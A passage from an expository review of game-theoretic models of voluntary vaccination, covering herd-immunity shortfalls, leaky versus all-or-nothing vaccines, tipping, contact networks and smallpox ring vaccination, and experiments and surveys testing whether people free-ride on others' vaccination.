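For COVID-19 in Britain in October 2020, Goodkin-Gold and colleagues use an R0 of 2.8, with 0.19 per cent of people infected and 6.2 per cent recovered. With these values, every susceptible person would get a perfect vaccine if r were below 0.0053. Such a low r is plausible for a safe vaccine against a dangerous disease, but not for a vaccine that people think is a tenth as bad as the infection.

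Coverage does not have to be universal to pass the herd immunity threshold. With these figures, cases would start to fall as soon as 57.9 per cent of the population had been vaccinated, in addition to those already immune. But so many people would already be infected that someone who declined at that point would still have a 10 per cent chance of catching the disease. People therefore keep buying the vaccine past the threshold if r is below about 0.1:

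| Relative vaccination cost, r | Share of the population vaccinated | Share infected after the vaccine arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 60.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 76.7% | 0.2% |
| Below 0.0053 | 93.6% | 0 |

A more contagious disease can lead to fewer infections because more people buy the vaccine. When r is 0.1, the share of people infected after the vaccine arrives falls from 3.6 to 1.9 per cent as R0 rises from 2.8 to 5.1, the value Goodkin-Gold and colleagues use for the Delta variant.

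These results depend on competition between sellers. A monopolist would have to cut its price to about half a per cent of the harm of an infection to sell a perfect vaccine to everyone. With the British figures it would never do so, however cheap the vaccine was to make. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues calculate that a monopolist selling a vaccine that is 80 per cent effective and costs almost nothing to make would charge 49 per cent of that harm and sell to 51 per cent of susceptible people, whereas competing sellers would reach them all.

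Goodkin-Gold and colleagues point out that earlier impossibility results left out the people already infected. Their result applies to a single generation facing an epidemic. Once the infection has gone, children born later run no risk, and the classical argument applies to their parents. Their model leaves out social distancing, which they call perhaps its key omission. People who stay at home during an epidemic lower everyone's risk, which reduces demand for the vaccine.

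### Vaccines that fail and vaccines that leak

An "all-or-nothing" vaccine protects some recipients completely and the rest not at all. A "leaky" vaccine gives every recipient partial protection, for example by halving the rate at which they catch the infection. Both types need the same coverage for herd immunity, (1 − 1/R0)/e, where e is the vaccine's efficacy. If e is below 1 − 1/R0, even universal vaccination cannot eliminate the disease.

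People have quite different incentives to take the two types of vaccine. An all-or-nothing vaccine reduces a recipient's risk by e times an unvaccinated person's risk. That risk falls as others vaccinate, so the benefit of vaccination falls too, and there is only one equilibrium, as with a perfect vaccine.

With a leaky vaccine, a recipient who is exposed often enough is likely to be infected eventually. Let x be the rate at which an unvaccinated person catches the infection, divided by the rate of death from other causes. An unvaccinated person's lifetime risk is x/(1 + x), a vaccinated person's is (1 − e)x/(1 + (1 − e)x), and the benefit of vaccination is the difference:

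ex/((1 + x)(1 + (1 − e)x)).

An imperfect vaccine gives little benefit when the infection is rare, because few people would catch it anyway, or when it is very common, because even vaccinated people catch it. The benefit is greatest in between, so when infection is very common, vaccination by others can make one's own more worthwhile, as in the model of Fu and colleagues.

*Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* (Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues, 2023) adds a leaky vaccine to the classical model and shows when each equilibrium exists. The table compares the two types of vaccine for an R0 of 5 and an r of 0.2.

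| Efficacy | Coverage needed for herd immunity | Voluntary coverage, all-or-nothing vaccine | Voluntary coverage, leaky vaccine | Share ever infected, leaky vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 75% | 75% | 5% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 82.5% | 84.7% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 100% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 7.3% |
| 70% | Impossible | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 60% | Impossible | 100% | 0% or 100% | 80% or 50% |
| 50% | Impossible | 100% | 0% | 80% |

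As efficacy drops from 100 to 70 per cent, voluntary coverage rises. Vaccinated people can still spread the infection, so the disease stays more common and the vaccine remains worth having. But more people fall ill with each drop in efficacy, so high coverage is not evidence that a voluntary programme is working well. At 50 per cent efficacy, everyone takes the all-or-nothing vaccine and nobody takes the leaky one. In an unvaccinated population, the leaky vaccine would lower a recipient's lifetime risk only from 80 to 67 per cent, which is not worth a cost of 0.2.

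Neither type brings voluntary coverage above the herd immunity threshold. Coverage reaches 100 per cent only when the vaccine is too weak to eliminate the disease. If the vaccine is strong enough, the classical argument still applies.

### Tipping

Game theorists call vaccinations strategic substitutes if each one makes the next less attractive, and strategic complements if each one makes the next more attractive. Heal and Kunreuther showed in *The Vaccination Game* (2005) that an imperfect vaccine can turn substitutes into complements. They compare this to airline security, where an airline that screens its own luggage is still at risk from bags transferred from airlines that don't, so screening is worth more to each airline if the others screen too.

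The leaky vaccine with 60 per cent efficacy lowers a recipient's lifetime risk from 80 to 62 per cent if nobody else is vaccinated, a benefit of 18 points. If everyone else is vaccinated, it lowers the risk from 71 to 50 per cent, a benefit of 21 points. If the drawbacks of vaccination equal 20 points of risk, a person does best to decline when everyone else declines and to vaccinate when everyone else vaccinates. Coverage then falls to zero if it starts below the tipping point of 59 per cent and rises to 100 per cent if it starts above it.

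A partial mandate can therefore encourage voluntary vaccination here, whereas it crowds it out in the classical model. Compelling just over 59 per cent of people to get vaccinated would give everyone else a selfish reason to do the same. Full coverage would also make everyone better off, reducing the average loss from 0.8 to 0.7, although half the population would still catch the disease.

*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies the smallest group whose change of behaviour can tip a population from a bad equilibrium to a good one, and shows that changing this group's behaviour is also the cheapest way to tip it. If everyone is identical, as in this example, the group may have to be a majority. A government would then need a large programme to start the process, but would not have to compel everyone.

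Heal and Kunreuther's 2005 paper also gives a sufficient condition for voluntary vaccination to eradicate a disease. Complementarity alone cannot be enough, because someone must still have a reason to vaccinate when the disease is about to disappear, such as a risk of infection from outside or the knowledge that their own refusal would let it return.

Tipping can also occur with a leaky vaccine that is good enough to eliminate the disease, but Augsburger and colleagues show that this requires an R0 above about 2.62 and a vaccine that seems fairly bad relative to the disease. With an R0 of 15 and an efficacy of 95 per cent, tipping occurs only if r is between 0.52 and 0.63. At an r of 0.6, coverage falls to zero if it starts below the tipping point of 57 per cent, and settles at 91 per cent if it starts above, still short of the 98 per cent needed for herd immunity. Parents would have to believe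 that the vaccine was more than half as bad as the disease, as some do during a scare. If a scare pushed coverage below the tipping point, coverage would keep falling until the vaccine seemed less bad relative to the disease.

In the model with births and random mixing, all-or-nothing vaccines do not produce several equilibria, because their benefit always falls as coverage rises, although Augsburger and colleagues expect these vaccines to produce several equilibria too. To predict a collapse in coverage, one therefore needs to know how a vaccine fails as well as how often.

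In *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak* (2022), the same team applied a similar model to mpox, then called monkeypox. They assumed that smallpox vaccines reduce the risk of infection by 85 per cent and that people can take them at any age. For some parameter values they again found several equilibria, and individuals often did best not to vaccinate. But they simply assumed that the disease was 2.5 times as costly as the vaccine. The model also treats everyone as equally exposed, although the 2022 outbreak mostly affected men who have sex with men, particularly those with new or multiple partners. People at high risk had much more reason to accept the vaccine than the average person in the model.

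### Protection that ends in adulthood

Protection from some vaccines wears off. This is a particular problem for diseases such as chickenpox and rubella, which are usually mild in children but can be severe in adults. Vaccination also raises the average age at infection, as in the classical model.

Chalub, Doutor and colleagues (2024), in *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination*, model a vaccine that protects some recipients for life and the others only until they grow up. In their main example, R0 is 8 and an infection in childhood is 15 per cent as bad as one in adulthood. If the vaccine lasts for life in 60 per cent of recipients, its benefit grows with coverage. Counting an adult infection as a loss of 1, vaccination reduces a person's expected loss by 0.11 if nobody else is vaccinated, 0.18 at half coverage and 0.25 at full coverage. Once a recipient's protection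 has worn off, their chance of catching the disease as an adult is 86 per cent if nobody else is vaccinated and 62 per cent if everyone is.

If the vaccine costs 0.35, nobody will pay for it. Suppose coverage is 50 per cent and the government begins to pay half the cost. Recipients then pay 0.175, slightly less than the benefit, and coverage rises to 100 per cent. The government can later reduce its share to about 30 per cent, and coverage stays at 100 per cent. As with the wish to conform, a temporary increase in support can have a lasting effect, but here some of the subsidy has to remain.

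In this example, the disease persists even if everyone is vaccinated, because too many people lose their protection. Eliminating it would require a vaccine that protects about 85 per cent of recipients for life. Chalub and colleagues prove that even with such a vaccine, voluntary coverage stays below the herd immunity threshold as long as recipients bear any part of the cost.

Self-interest can also lead to too much vaccination. Suppose taking a vaccine carries a loss of only 0.01, but its protection lasts for life in just 38 per cent of recipients. If everyone takes it, each person's expected loss is 0.48. Declining would raise that to 0.51, so nobody has a reason to do so. But without any vaccination, the average loss would be 0.46, because more people would catch the disease in childhood, when it is mild. Bhattacharyya and Bauch describe a similar result for chickenpox, where equilibrium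 coverage can be higher than the social optimum.

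## Who meets whom: contact networks and the eradication of smallpox

Nearly all the models so far assume random mixing, meaning an infected person is as likely to infect a stranger across the country as someone in the same house. This is a fair approximation for measles, which spreads through the air, but a poor one for smallpox, which usually needed prolonged face-to-face contact. Wang and colleagues write that theories based on random mixing lose much of their predictive value for diseases that spread through close contact.

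Smallpox is also hard to reconcile with the impossibility result. It had been eradicated worldwide by 1980, although vaccination was voluntary in many places and compulsory in only some Indian states. People often kept choosing the vaccine without being paid, even as outbreaks became rare. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, asked how this could happen if self-interest always stops short of herd immunity.

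With the death risks that Bauch and colleagues assumed, the classical model's shortfall in smallpox vaccination is so small that chance would soon end transmission. But that calculation assumes that parents know the true risks and that the vaccine has no drawback besides the risk of death. Perisic and Bauch looked for an explanation of eradication that would hold even if the vaccine were much less attractive, and found one in the pattern of contacts between people.

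### Deciding by a neighbour's health

Perisic and Bauch's model is a network of 5,000 people with an average of 10 contacts each. The links are random and fixed, and the infection spreads only along them. Ten people are infected at the start. An infected person becomes infectious after about 12 days and stays so for about 19, with a 2 per cent chance per day of infecting each susceptible contact. Without vaccination, an infected person would infect about three of their ten contacts. The disease kills 30 per cent of those who catch it. The vaccine is free, works in 95 per cent of recipients and kills one in a thousand. That death rate is far too high for the real smallpox vaccine, but Perisic and Bauch chose it because people tend to exaggerate vaccine risks.

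Every day, each unvaccinated person decides whether to get vaccinated that day. Let q be the daily chance of catching the infection from one infected contact. Someone with k infected contacts then has a chance of

λ = 1 − (1 − q)^k

of catching it that day. Everyone who survives can expect another 40 years of life. If d_v and d_s are the risks of dying from the vaccine and from the disease, and e is the vaccine's efficacy, the expected years of life are:

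decline today: 40(1 − λd_s)

vaccinate today: 40(1 − d_v)(1 − (1 − e)λd_s)

Vaccination is the better choice if

λ > d_v/(d_s(e + d_v(1 − e))).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.0035. A single infected contact raises λ to 0.02, nearly six times as much, so everyone in contact with a case gets vaccinated at once. Everyone else has a λ of zero and declines. The vaccinated contacts form a ring around the case, and the infection gets past it only occasionally, mostly where the vaccine has failed. Perisic and Bauch call this voluntary ring vaccination.

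Under random mixing, the same selfish people would let the infection spread. Ten cases would cause two infections a day among 5,000 people, so each person's daily risk would be 0.04 per cent, and nobody would want the vaccine until about 88 people were infectious at once. On the network, ten cases expose about 100 people to a daily risk of 2 per cent and everyone else to none.

### More contacts, the same total risk

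Perisic and Bauch then raised the average number of contacts and lowered q in proportion, which kept the total risk across an infected person's contacts constant. The decision rule gives the following results.

| Average number of contacts | Daily risk from one infected contact | Infected contacts needed before a person vaccinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2 |
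| 500 | 0.04% | 9 |

By this rule, one infected contact is enough to make people vaccinate as long as they have no more than 57 contacts on average. Above that number, they wait for a second infected contact. Hardly anyone has two early in an outbreak, so the first cases infect others freely. In the simulations, the infection then spread through the whole network until almost everyone had caught it or been vaccinated. Below the threshold, few people were infected or vaccinated.

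It matters that the total risk stays the same. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *Voluntary Vaccination through Self-organizing Behaviors on Locally-mixed Social Networks*, found that people become more willing to vaccinate as the average number of contacts rises, but in their model more contacts also mean more risk.

The people in Perisic and Bauch's model weigh the vaccine's whole risk against only one day's risk of infection, as if getting through the day unvaccinated were as good as being immune. Perisic and Bauch acknowledge that this assumption makes refusal too attractive, but they chose it to give voluntary vaccination a hard test. If people counted the full 19 days that a contact is infectious, the switch would come at about 1,080 contacts.

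In a follow-up, Perisic and Bauch, in *A simulation analysis to characterize the dynamics of vaccinating behaviour*, tried other assumptions. With 10 contacts each, people have to believe that the vaccine is about 50 times safer than the disease before a single infected contact will persuade them. They do not all have to act immediately. The rings held as long as people with a reason to vaccinate had at least a 20 per cent chance of doing so each day. (Perisic and Bauch write that 5 per cent could be enough, but in their own simulations epidemics grew sharply below 20.)

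### Why measles is different

A person with measles could infect any of a very large number of people through the air but infects only 10 to 20, so the risk to each is small. Perisic and Bauch therefore place measles above the threshold and smallpox below it.

Their results suggest that the number of contacts is only part of the reason. When they gave the smallpox vaccine a realistic risk of death, voluntary vaccination contained the outbreak at every number of contacts they tried. If that risk is one in a million, the simple rule predicts the switch at about 57,000 contacts, more than ten times the population of the model. They attribute the difference from their first simulations mainly to the lower vaccine risk.

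By the same rule, even measles could belong in the same category as smallpox. With an R0 of 16 and an infectious period of a week, a case causes just over two infections a day. If the case has 1,000 possible contacts, each faces a daily risk of 0.23 per cent, which would justify a perfect vaccine with an r below 0.0023. A more serious obstacle is that people have to know when one of their contacts is infected. The family of a smallpox patient would almost certainly notice, but someone who has shared a waiting room with a child with measles may never find out.

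### How much of the eradication was voluntary?

Smallpox suits the model in other ways. Its symptoms are unmistakable and appear at about the time the patient becomes infectious. People vaccinated within three days of catching the virus usually do not become infectious, so a person who waits until a relative falls ill can still be vaccinated in time.

The history fits less well with the idea that people formed the rings themselves. Ring vaccination was an official strategy in the last stages of the eradication programme, and it depends on someone finding each case, tracing the contacts and bringing them the vaccine. Morsky and Bauch (2012), in *Outcome Inelasticity and Outcome Variability in Behaviour-Incidence Models*, include this in a later version of the model by allowing only the contacts of a known case to have the vaccine. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing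 and ring vaccination* simulates the health service's work. The chance of keeping an outbreak below 500 cases rose with the number of ring vaccinations staff could carry out per day, assuming they found 95 per cent of household contacts.

Self-interest can explain why people would accept a vaccine from a health worker when a neighbour had smallpox, but not how the neighbour's case was found. Perisic and Bauch also don't estimate how many people accepted willingly and how many did so because the law or an official required it. They could have compared Indian states that had compulsory vaccination with those that did not, but they didn't. Their model shows only that selfish people could have eradicated smallpox with the help of a good health service.

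Real contacts also change from day to day. Morsky and Bauch replaced a fixed share of the links in their network every day. When few links changed, the rings of vaccinated people still contained the outbreak. When 10 to 20 per cent changed daily, the result became unpredictable. Some simulated outbreaks ended after a few vaccinations, while others led much of the population to get vaccinated because patients kept meeting new people. Few people caught the infection in either case, since the new contacts also got vaccinated quickly. Morsky and Bauch note that with a realistic vaccine risk, every outbreak would have been controlled rapidly.

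### Containment without herd immunity

Voluntary ring vaccination ends an outbreak while coverage is still far below the herd immunity threshold. In the network where each person has 10 contacts, a case would infect about three others, so the threshold is near 70 per cent. The rings around the first ten cases contain only about 100 people, or 2 per cent of the population. Everybody else remains susceptible and has no selfish reason to get vaccinated, because none of their contacts is infected.

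On a network, then, self-interest still leaves coverage below the herd immunity threshold, but the infection need not persist. In the classical model, parents choose once, at their child's birth, so vaccination has to prevent transmission in advance. If people can wait for a case before deciding, far fewer vaccinations are needed. At the network model's vaccine risk, vaccinating 70 per cent of the 5,000 people in advance would on average cause three or four deaths, whereas vaccinating 100 people would cause 0.1. The selfish outcome is therefore close to the social optimum here, even though coverage is very low.

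Such a population is safe only as long as it can respond to each new case. For smallpox, this stopped mattering once the disease was eradicated worldwide, because no further cases could arrive. If a disease still circulates abroad, people would have to form new rings after every importation, using a vaccine that works quickly. The influenza vaccine takes about two weeks to give protection, by which time a sick colleague has usually recovered. In their follow-up, Perisic and Bauch found that outbreaks remained small if the vaccine took effect within 10 days. If it took much longer than 15 days, most of the population usually ended up either vaccinated or infected, unless infected people took about as long to become infectious.

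### Copying one's neighbours

People on a network may also copy their contacts' vaccination choices. *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks* (Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2011) models this for an infection like influenza, using the Fermi imitation rule, with people copying only their own contacts.

They found that coverage falls further below the Nash equilibrium as people become better at copying whoever did well, even under random mixing. If people respond very strongly to differences in results, they copy anyone who did better, however small the difference. A vaccinated person will then copy any unvaccinated person who stayed well, and an unvaccinated person who fell ill will copy anyone who was vaccinated. The two kinds of switch balance only when half of the unvaccinated fall ill, whatever the value of r. For an R0 of 2.5 and an r of 0.1, this lowers coverage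 from 58 per cent at the Nash equilibrium to 45 per cent, and raises the share of people infected in a season from 4 to 28 per cent.

A contact network raises vaccination coverage when the vaccine is cheap and lowers it when the vaccine is expensive. Wang and colleagues call this a double-edged sword, and report that the effect is stronger when some people have many more contacts than others. On a square grid, where each person has four neighbours, enough people vaccinate to stop the epidemic if the cost is low enough. One unvaccinated person among vaccinated neighbours is safe and does little harm, but if the neighbours also refuse, they form a cluster through which the infection can spread. Above a critical cost, coverage falls sharply. According to the Harvard Gazette (2010), the spread of vaccine avoidance through a network can turn a minor local outbreak into an epidemic four times as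 large.

With an imperfect vaccine, the drop in coverage can be extreme. In the 2025 model by Fu and colleagues, where the vaccine is 80 per cent effective, coverage on a grid flips between everyone and no one when vaccination costs only 1 or 2 per cent as much as infection. Giving 2 per cent of people a fixed aversion to the vaccine more than halves the cost at which coverage collapses.

Total coverage is also a less reliable guide to safety when people copy each other. *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks* (Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compared imitators with people who calculate their own best choice, on three networks of 5,000 people, one of them based on contact patterns in Vancouver. When the cost of vaccination was low, imitation raised coverage but never made epidemics smaller, and over a range of costs it made them larger. Vaccinated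 people tended to have vaccinated contacts, who gained little from their protection, while unvaccinated people were connected to each other. The effect was strongest near the herd immunity threshold. A population of imitators can therefore reach the coverage that would stop an infection under random mixing and still have an epidemic, much as measles spread through a religious minority in the Netherlands.

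### Local and population-wide information

The rings in Perisic and Bauch's model form because people react to illness among their own contacts. Sharma, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Epidemic prevalence information on social networks can mediate emergent collective outcomes*, tested what happens if people respond to the number of cases in the whole population instead. They simulated epidemics on the recorded social networks of villages in southern India. Each unvaccinated person in the model chooses the Nash equilibrium of a small game whose payoffs depend on how common the infection is and how many of that person's contacts are immune.

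In one village of 1,180 people with about 10 contacts each, the results were:

| Information people use | Share vaccinated | Share infected |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among their own contacts | 22% | 17% |
| Cases in the whole village | 19% | 42% |

The numbers of vaccinations were similar, but their timing and location differed. At the start, 0.5 per cent of the village was infected, which was too low to prompt people who went by the village total to vaccinate. For someone with one infected contact out of ten, the local figure was already 10 per cent. People with local information began to vaccinate almost immediately, and their vaccinations were next to the cases in the network. People who went by the village total did not start until day 20, and their vaccinations were scattered over the network.

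Sharma and colleagues chose payoffs that put the outcomes in a plausible order and did not measure them from real people, so the sizes of these differences are only illustrative. The direction is more robust, because local information led to fewer infections at every R0 they tried and with 127 different sets of payoffs. In a middle range of R0, more people got vaccinated when they relied on the population-wide figure than when they had local information, yet more of them caught the disease.

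## Do people free-ride? Experiments, surveys and vaccination records

Nearly all the models assume that people are less willing to get vaccinated when others already are. This is hard to test because people also go unvaccinated for other reasons. A free-rider would accept the vaccine at 20 per cent coverage and decline it at 90, whereas someone who distrusts the manufacturer or cannot get to a clinic would go without it at either level.

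Other theories predict that high coverage makes people more willing to get vaccinated. *Does social influence affect COVID-19 vaccination intention among the unvaccinated?* (2022) suggests that seeing others take a new vaccine may encourage hesitant people, especially if they worry about side effects. People who like to conform would also become more willing. An experiment that tells people about others' vaccination therefore measures the net effect of these opposing responses, and an average effect of zero may mean that some people became more willing and others less.

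The predicted response also depends on the disease. In the classical model, a rise in coverage from 42 to 62 per cent lowers an unvaccinated person's risk of infection from 43 to 12 per cent if R0 is 3, but only from 89 to 82 per cent if R0 is 15. A purely selfish person would have little reason to react to the smaller drop. For measles, one would expect free-riding only when coverage is already high.

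### Games played for money

In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* (2014), Ibuka, Li and colleagues tested the claim on 269 Rutgers University undergraduates. The students played in groups of eight to ten for 24 rounds, each representing an influenza season. A vaccine cost 20 or 60 points and halved both the chance of infection and the points lost to it. Without the vaccine, infection cost a "young" player 100 points and an "elderly" player 150 or 400. Everyone's risk fell as more of the group got vaccinated. After each round, players learned how many had chosen the vaccine. At the end, they received one cent for every two points they had left.

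Players took the vaccine in 53 per cent of their decisions. Ibuka and colleagues estimate that a player was 19 percentage points less likely to take it if all the others had done so in the previous round than if none had. They found a drop among both young and elderly players, at both prices, and for both mild and severe influenza.

If players had followed their self-interest exactly, the effect would have been much larger. In the rounds with a high risk of infection, every player did best to vaccinate if coverage was 40 per cent or less, and to decline if it was 80 per cent or more. The probability of vaccinating should therefore have fallen from 100 per cent to zero, but it fell from an estimated 83 per cent to 57 per cent. Uncertainty may explain part of the difference, because players knew only what the others had done last time, and the price, severity and risk changed every three rounds.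 As in Lim and Zhang's experiment, players responded to incentives in the predicted direction but imprecisely.

Each past infection also raised a player's probability of vaccinating by about 7 percentage points. Past infections should not have mattered, because an infection in one round had no effect on the risk in the next.

Several of the same researchers had used a similar game to study whether young people would get vaccinated to protect the elderly. In *Using Game Theory to Examine Incentives in Influenza Vaccination Behavior* (2012), Chapman and colleagues designed the game so that vaccinating young players contributed more to herd immunity, to match the way influenza spreads. According to Rutgers University, 287 students took part. The experimenters paid half the groups according to each player's points and the other half according to the group's total.

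When players were paid individually, more elderly than young players got vaccinated, as self-interest predicts. More young than elderly players did so when payment was by group, and the groups earned more points. A group would have done best if all its young players and none of its elderly players had got vaccinated, but behaviour was much less extreme. The experiment shows that young players mostly ignored the benefit to others unless they were paid for it. It is weaker evidence of free-riding, since young players may also have declined vaccination simply because they lost fewer points to influenza.

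Böhm, Betsch and Korn (2016), in *Selfish-rational non-vaccination*, introduced a game called I-Vax, which several later experiments have used. Vaccinated players risk side effects, and unvaccinated players risk an infection that becomes less likely as more people vaccinate. Montagni, Mabchour and Tzourio (2020), in *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake*, report that 180 students in Germany played it in eight sessions. Böhm, Betsch and Korn conclude that players responded strategically to these incentives. They also found two influences that the classical model leaves out: players who cared more about others' results were more likely to vaccinate, and the costs of side effects influenced decisions more than the costs of disease did.

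The second influence is omission bias, a tendency to mind harm caused by action more than harm caused by inaction. In the classical model, it has the same effect as a higher relative vaccination cost, r. It lowers coverage even if everyone knows the true risks, and makes people look more like free-riders than they are.

Korn (2020), in *Vaccination as social interaction*, used the same game to test how people respond when newcomers are already vaccinated. After playing I-Vax in groups of twelve, 96 people imagined that a group of refugees was about to join their own, and learned how well vaccinated the refugees were. The better vaccinated the refugees were, the less willing people were to get vaccinated themselves, especially in groups that had vaccinated more in the past. This fits the classical model, where additional immunity reduces an unvaccinated person's risk most when coverage is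 already high. But this part was hypothetical, and the participants had just spent 20 rounds learning how other people's vaccination affected their payoffs.

In another of Korn's experiments, players could see how often a separate group got vaccinated. That group could not infect or protect them, and its vaccination rate had no significant effect on their decisions. People may therefore pay attention to others' immunity mainly when it affects their own risk.

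### Twelve weeks on a Danish campus

Laboratory games make it unusually clear how other people's choices affect one's own risk. In *Using smartphones to study vaccination decisions in the wild*, Girardini, Stopczynski and colleagues (2024) made this connection less obvious by running a game called I-Vax on the phones of 494 students at a Danish university. A virtual infection passed between phones by Bluetooth when students came within about ten metres of each other. The game had 12 week-long rounds, and players could take a virtual vaccine at any time, which gave complete protection after eight hours. The players with the most points at the end won iPads and fitness trackers.

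For the first four weeks, players received no information about others. For the next four, the app showed them how many of the people they had met the day before were infected, vaccinated or still susceptible. For the last four, it showed these figures for all players. The share of others vaccinated in one round had no significant effect on decisions in the next, whether the figure was for a player's own contacts or for everyone.

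Among unvaccinated players, catching the infection multiplied the odds of vaccinating in the next round by almost seven. Vaccinated players were about equally likely to vaccinate again whether or not they had had side effects. This pattern is the reverse of omission bias. It also differs from the earlier I-Vax experiment, in which Montagni and colleagues report that side effects made players more likely to change their minds.

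These results suggest that people may learn to free-ride without thinking about herd immunity. Someone who skips the vaccine and stays well has no reason to change, and high coverage makes this outcome more common. But the study, which Girardini and colleagues describe as exploratory, is weak evidence that people ignore what others do. Some outbreaks died out by chance, players lost interest as the weeks passed, and everyone received the three kinds of information in the same order.

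### Does explaining herd immunity backfire?

If people decline vaccines because other people's vaccinations already protect them, health authorities might do better not to mention herd immunity. Betsch, Böhm and colleagues (2017) tested this in *On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy*, using an online experiment with 2,107 people in South Korea, India, Vietnam, Hong Kong, the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. They excluded the 145 Indian participants from their main analysis because India resembled neither the eastern nor the western group of countries.

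Participants read about two invented diseases, one with an R0 of 3 and one with an R0 of 15. They learned that either 42 or 62 per cent of the population was vaccinated, and how likely an unvaccinated person was to catch the disease. Betsch and colleagues calculated this likelihood with the classical formula for π(p). The vaccine had a 30 per cent chance of causing side effects that resembled the disease, so r was in effect 0.3. Participants then rated their intention to get vaccinated from 0 to 100.

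| R0 | Coverage | Risk of infection without the vaccine | Best choice for a selfish person | Average intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 43% | Vaccinate | 60.3 |
| 3 | 62% | 12% | Decline | 54.6 |
| 15 | 42% | 89% | Vaccinate | No significant difference; 76.2 overall |
| 15 | 62% | 82% | Vaccinate | No significant difference; 76.2 overall |

The pattern fits the classical model, because higher coverage lowered intentions only where it changed the best selfish choice. But the difference was less than 6 points on a 100-point scale, even though the vaccine had gone from clearly worth having to clearly not worth having. Participants may also have reacted only to the lower risk, without considering that other people's vaccination had caused it.

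Some participants had first read an explanation of herd immunity or used an interactive simulation of it. For the less contagious disease, these explanations raised the average intention to get vaccinated from 53.0 to 58.6. Almost all of the increase came from western countries, where intentions rose from 45.0 to 56.6. In the eastern countries they stayed at about 61. Betsch and colleagues attribute part of the regional difference to stronger concern for the group in the eastern countries, where people were more willing to get vaccinated even without an explanation.

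The explanations ended with one of two messages. The first was that participants could protect others by getting vaccinated. The second, which comes close to inviting people to free-ride, was that the more people around them were vaccinated, the more likely they were to be safe without the vaccine. At 62 per cent coverage, a written explanation with the second message did not reduce intentions to vaccinate, which were about 1 point higher than with no explanation. With the first message, they were nearly 7 points higher. The interactive simulation raised intentions by about 9 points on average, whatever the message or the coverage.

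Explaining herd immunity gives people a selfish reason to decline a vaccine and an unselfish reason to accept it. In this experiment the unselfish reason had more influence, but the design favoured that outcome. Participants already knew the exact risk of infection, so they could not learn from the explanation that the risk was lower than they had thought. Parents who believe that an unvaccinated child is always in danger might react differently if they learned otherwise.

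More recent evidence also suggests that explaining community protection does not reduce willingness to vaccinate on average. *Health Games* (Böhm, Betsch and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a nine-year research project, summarises a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 101,720 participants. Explaining that vaccination protects the community increased willingness by 0.12 standard deviations, or by 0.29 when people could experience the effect through a simulation or virtual reality. On the scale Betsch and colleagues used, 0.12 standard deviations is between 3 and 4 points.

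Information can also have the opposite effect. *Health Games* describes an experiment in which recommending a vaccine to particular risk groups made everyone else less willing to take it. They may have been free-riding, if they expected to be protected once the risk groups were vaccinated. They may also have concluded that the disease was no danger to them, which would make them less willing even if the vaccine protected only the people who took it.

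Another result in *Health Games* suggests that people do not make the calculation the theory assumes. In eight studies with more than 7,900 people, participants were less willing to take a less effective vaccine. The researchers call this a fallacy, because a weaker vaccine protects the community less, which makes one's own vaccination more important. Medical staff made the same supposed mistake. The classical model partly supports the researchers' view, since voluntary coverage can rise as a vaccine becomes less effective. However, a weak leaky vaccine may protect the recipient too little to be worth taking, so preferring a more effective vaccine is not always a mistake.

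### COVID-19 and influenza vaccines

Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2021) studied COVID-19 vaccination when people were about to face the decision in real life. Their paper, *The importance of Social Norms against Strategic Effects*, estimated the strength of three responses to other people's vaccination: herding, social norms and free-riding. They found that herding and norms outweighed free-riding, and that norms were a major influence. Responses varied considerably with demographics and political views. These estimates are more informative than a simple average effect, which could hide free-riding behind stronger influences.

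In an experiment reported in *Messages that increase COVID-19 vaccine acceptance* (2021), researchers told people in six Latin American countries what share of their compatriots were willing to get vaccinated. People changed their beliefs about uptake to match, so they had evidently paid attention. But those who learned that others were more willing than they had thought did not become less willing themselves, as free-riding predicts, or more willing, as conformity predicts. The information was about intentions, however, and someone who plans to rely on others might wait until those others have actually been vaccinated.

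Students in Qingdao, China, did respond as free-riders would. *Student COVID-19 vaccination preferences in China* (2022) reports a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in several features at once. The students were less inclined to get vaccinated when many of their acquaintances already had been, and the effect was strongest among those who disliked risk. The result may differ from the Latin American one because the Chinese students were asked about acquaintances, whose immunity affects a person's own risk more than the immunity of a whole country does. This is a guess, since the two studies also differ in population, date and method.

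*Bandwagoning, free‐riding and heterogeneity in influenza vaccine decisions* (2022) tested messages that gave different vaccination coverage rates. People who read that coverage was 65 per cent or more reported a stronger intention to get vaccinated. Any free-riding was therefore weaker than the wish to join the majority, although the design could not measure the two separately.

A free-rider also has to believe that others are vaccinated. In two studies in Rome in the summer of 2021, with 887 and 412 participants, vaccine-hesitant people strongly underestimated how many others accepted the COVID-19 vaccine, even as coverage in the region rose. People with this belief have less reason to rely on others for protection. *Vaccine-hesitant people misperceive the social norm of vaccination* interprets the underestimate as a false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that others think as you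 do. Correcting the mistake had no clear effect on hesitancy, possibly because Italy introduced a health certificate during the study, which gave people a separate reason to get vaccinated.

### The reasons people give

In surveys that ask about each reason separately, fear of the vaccine is usually more common than reliance on others. *COVID-19 Vaccination Willingness among Chinese Adults under the Free Vaccination Policy* (2021) reports that only 3.7 per cent of respondents would refuse a free vaccine. Of those who would refuse, 51 per cent were worried about safety and side effects, 13 per cent did not believe the vaccine worked, and 9 per cent thought they would not be infected and did not need it. The last group, even if all of them were free-riders, made up only about one in 300 of the adults surveyed.

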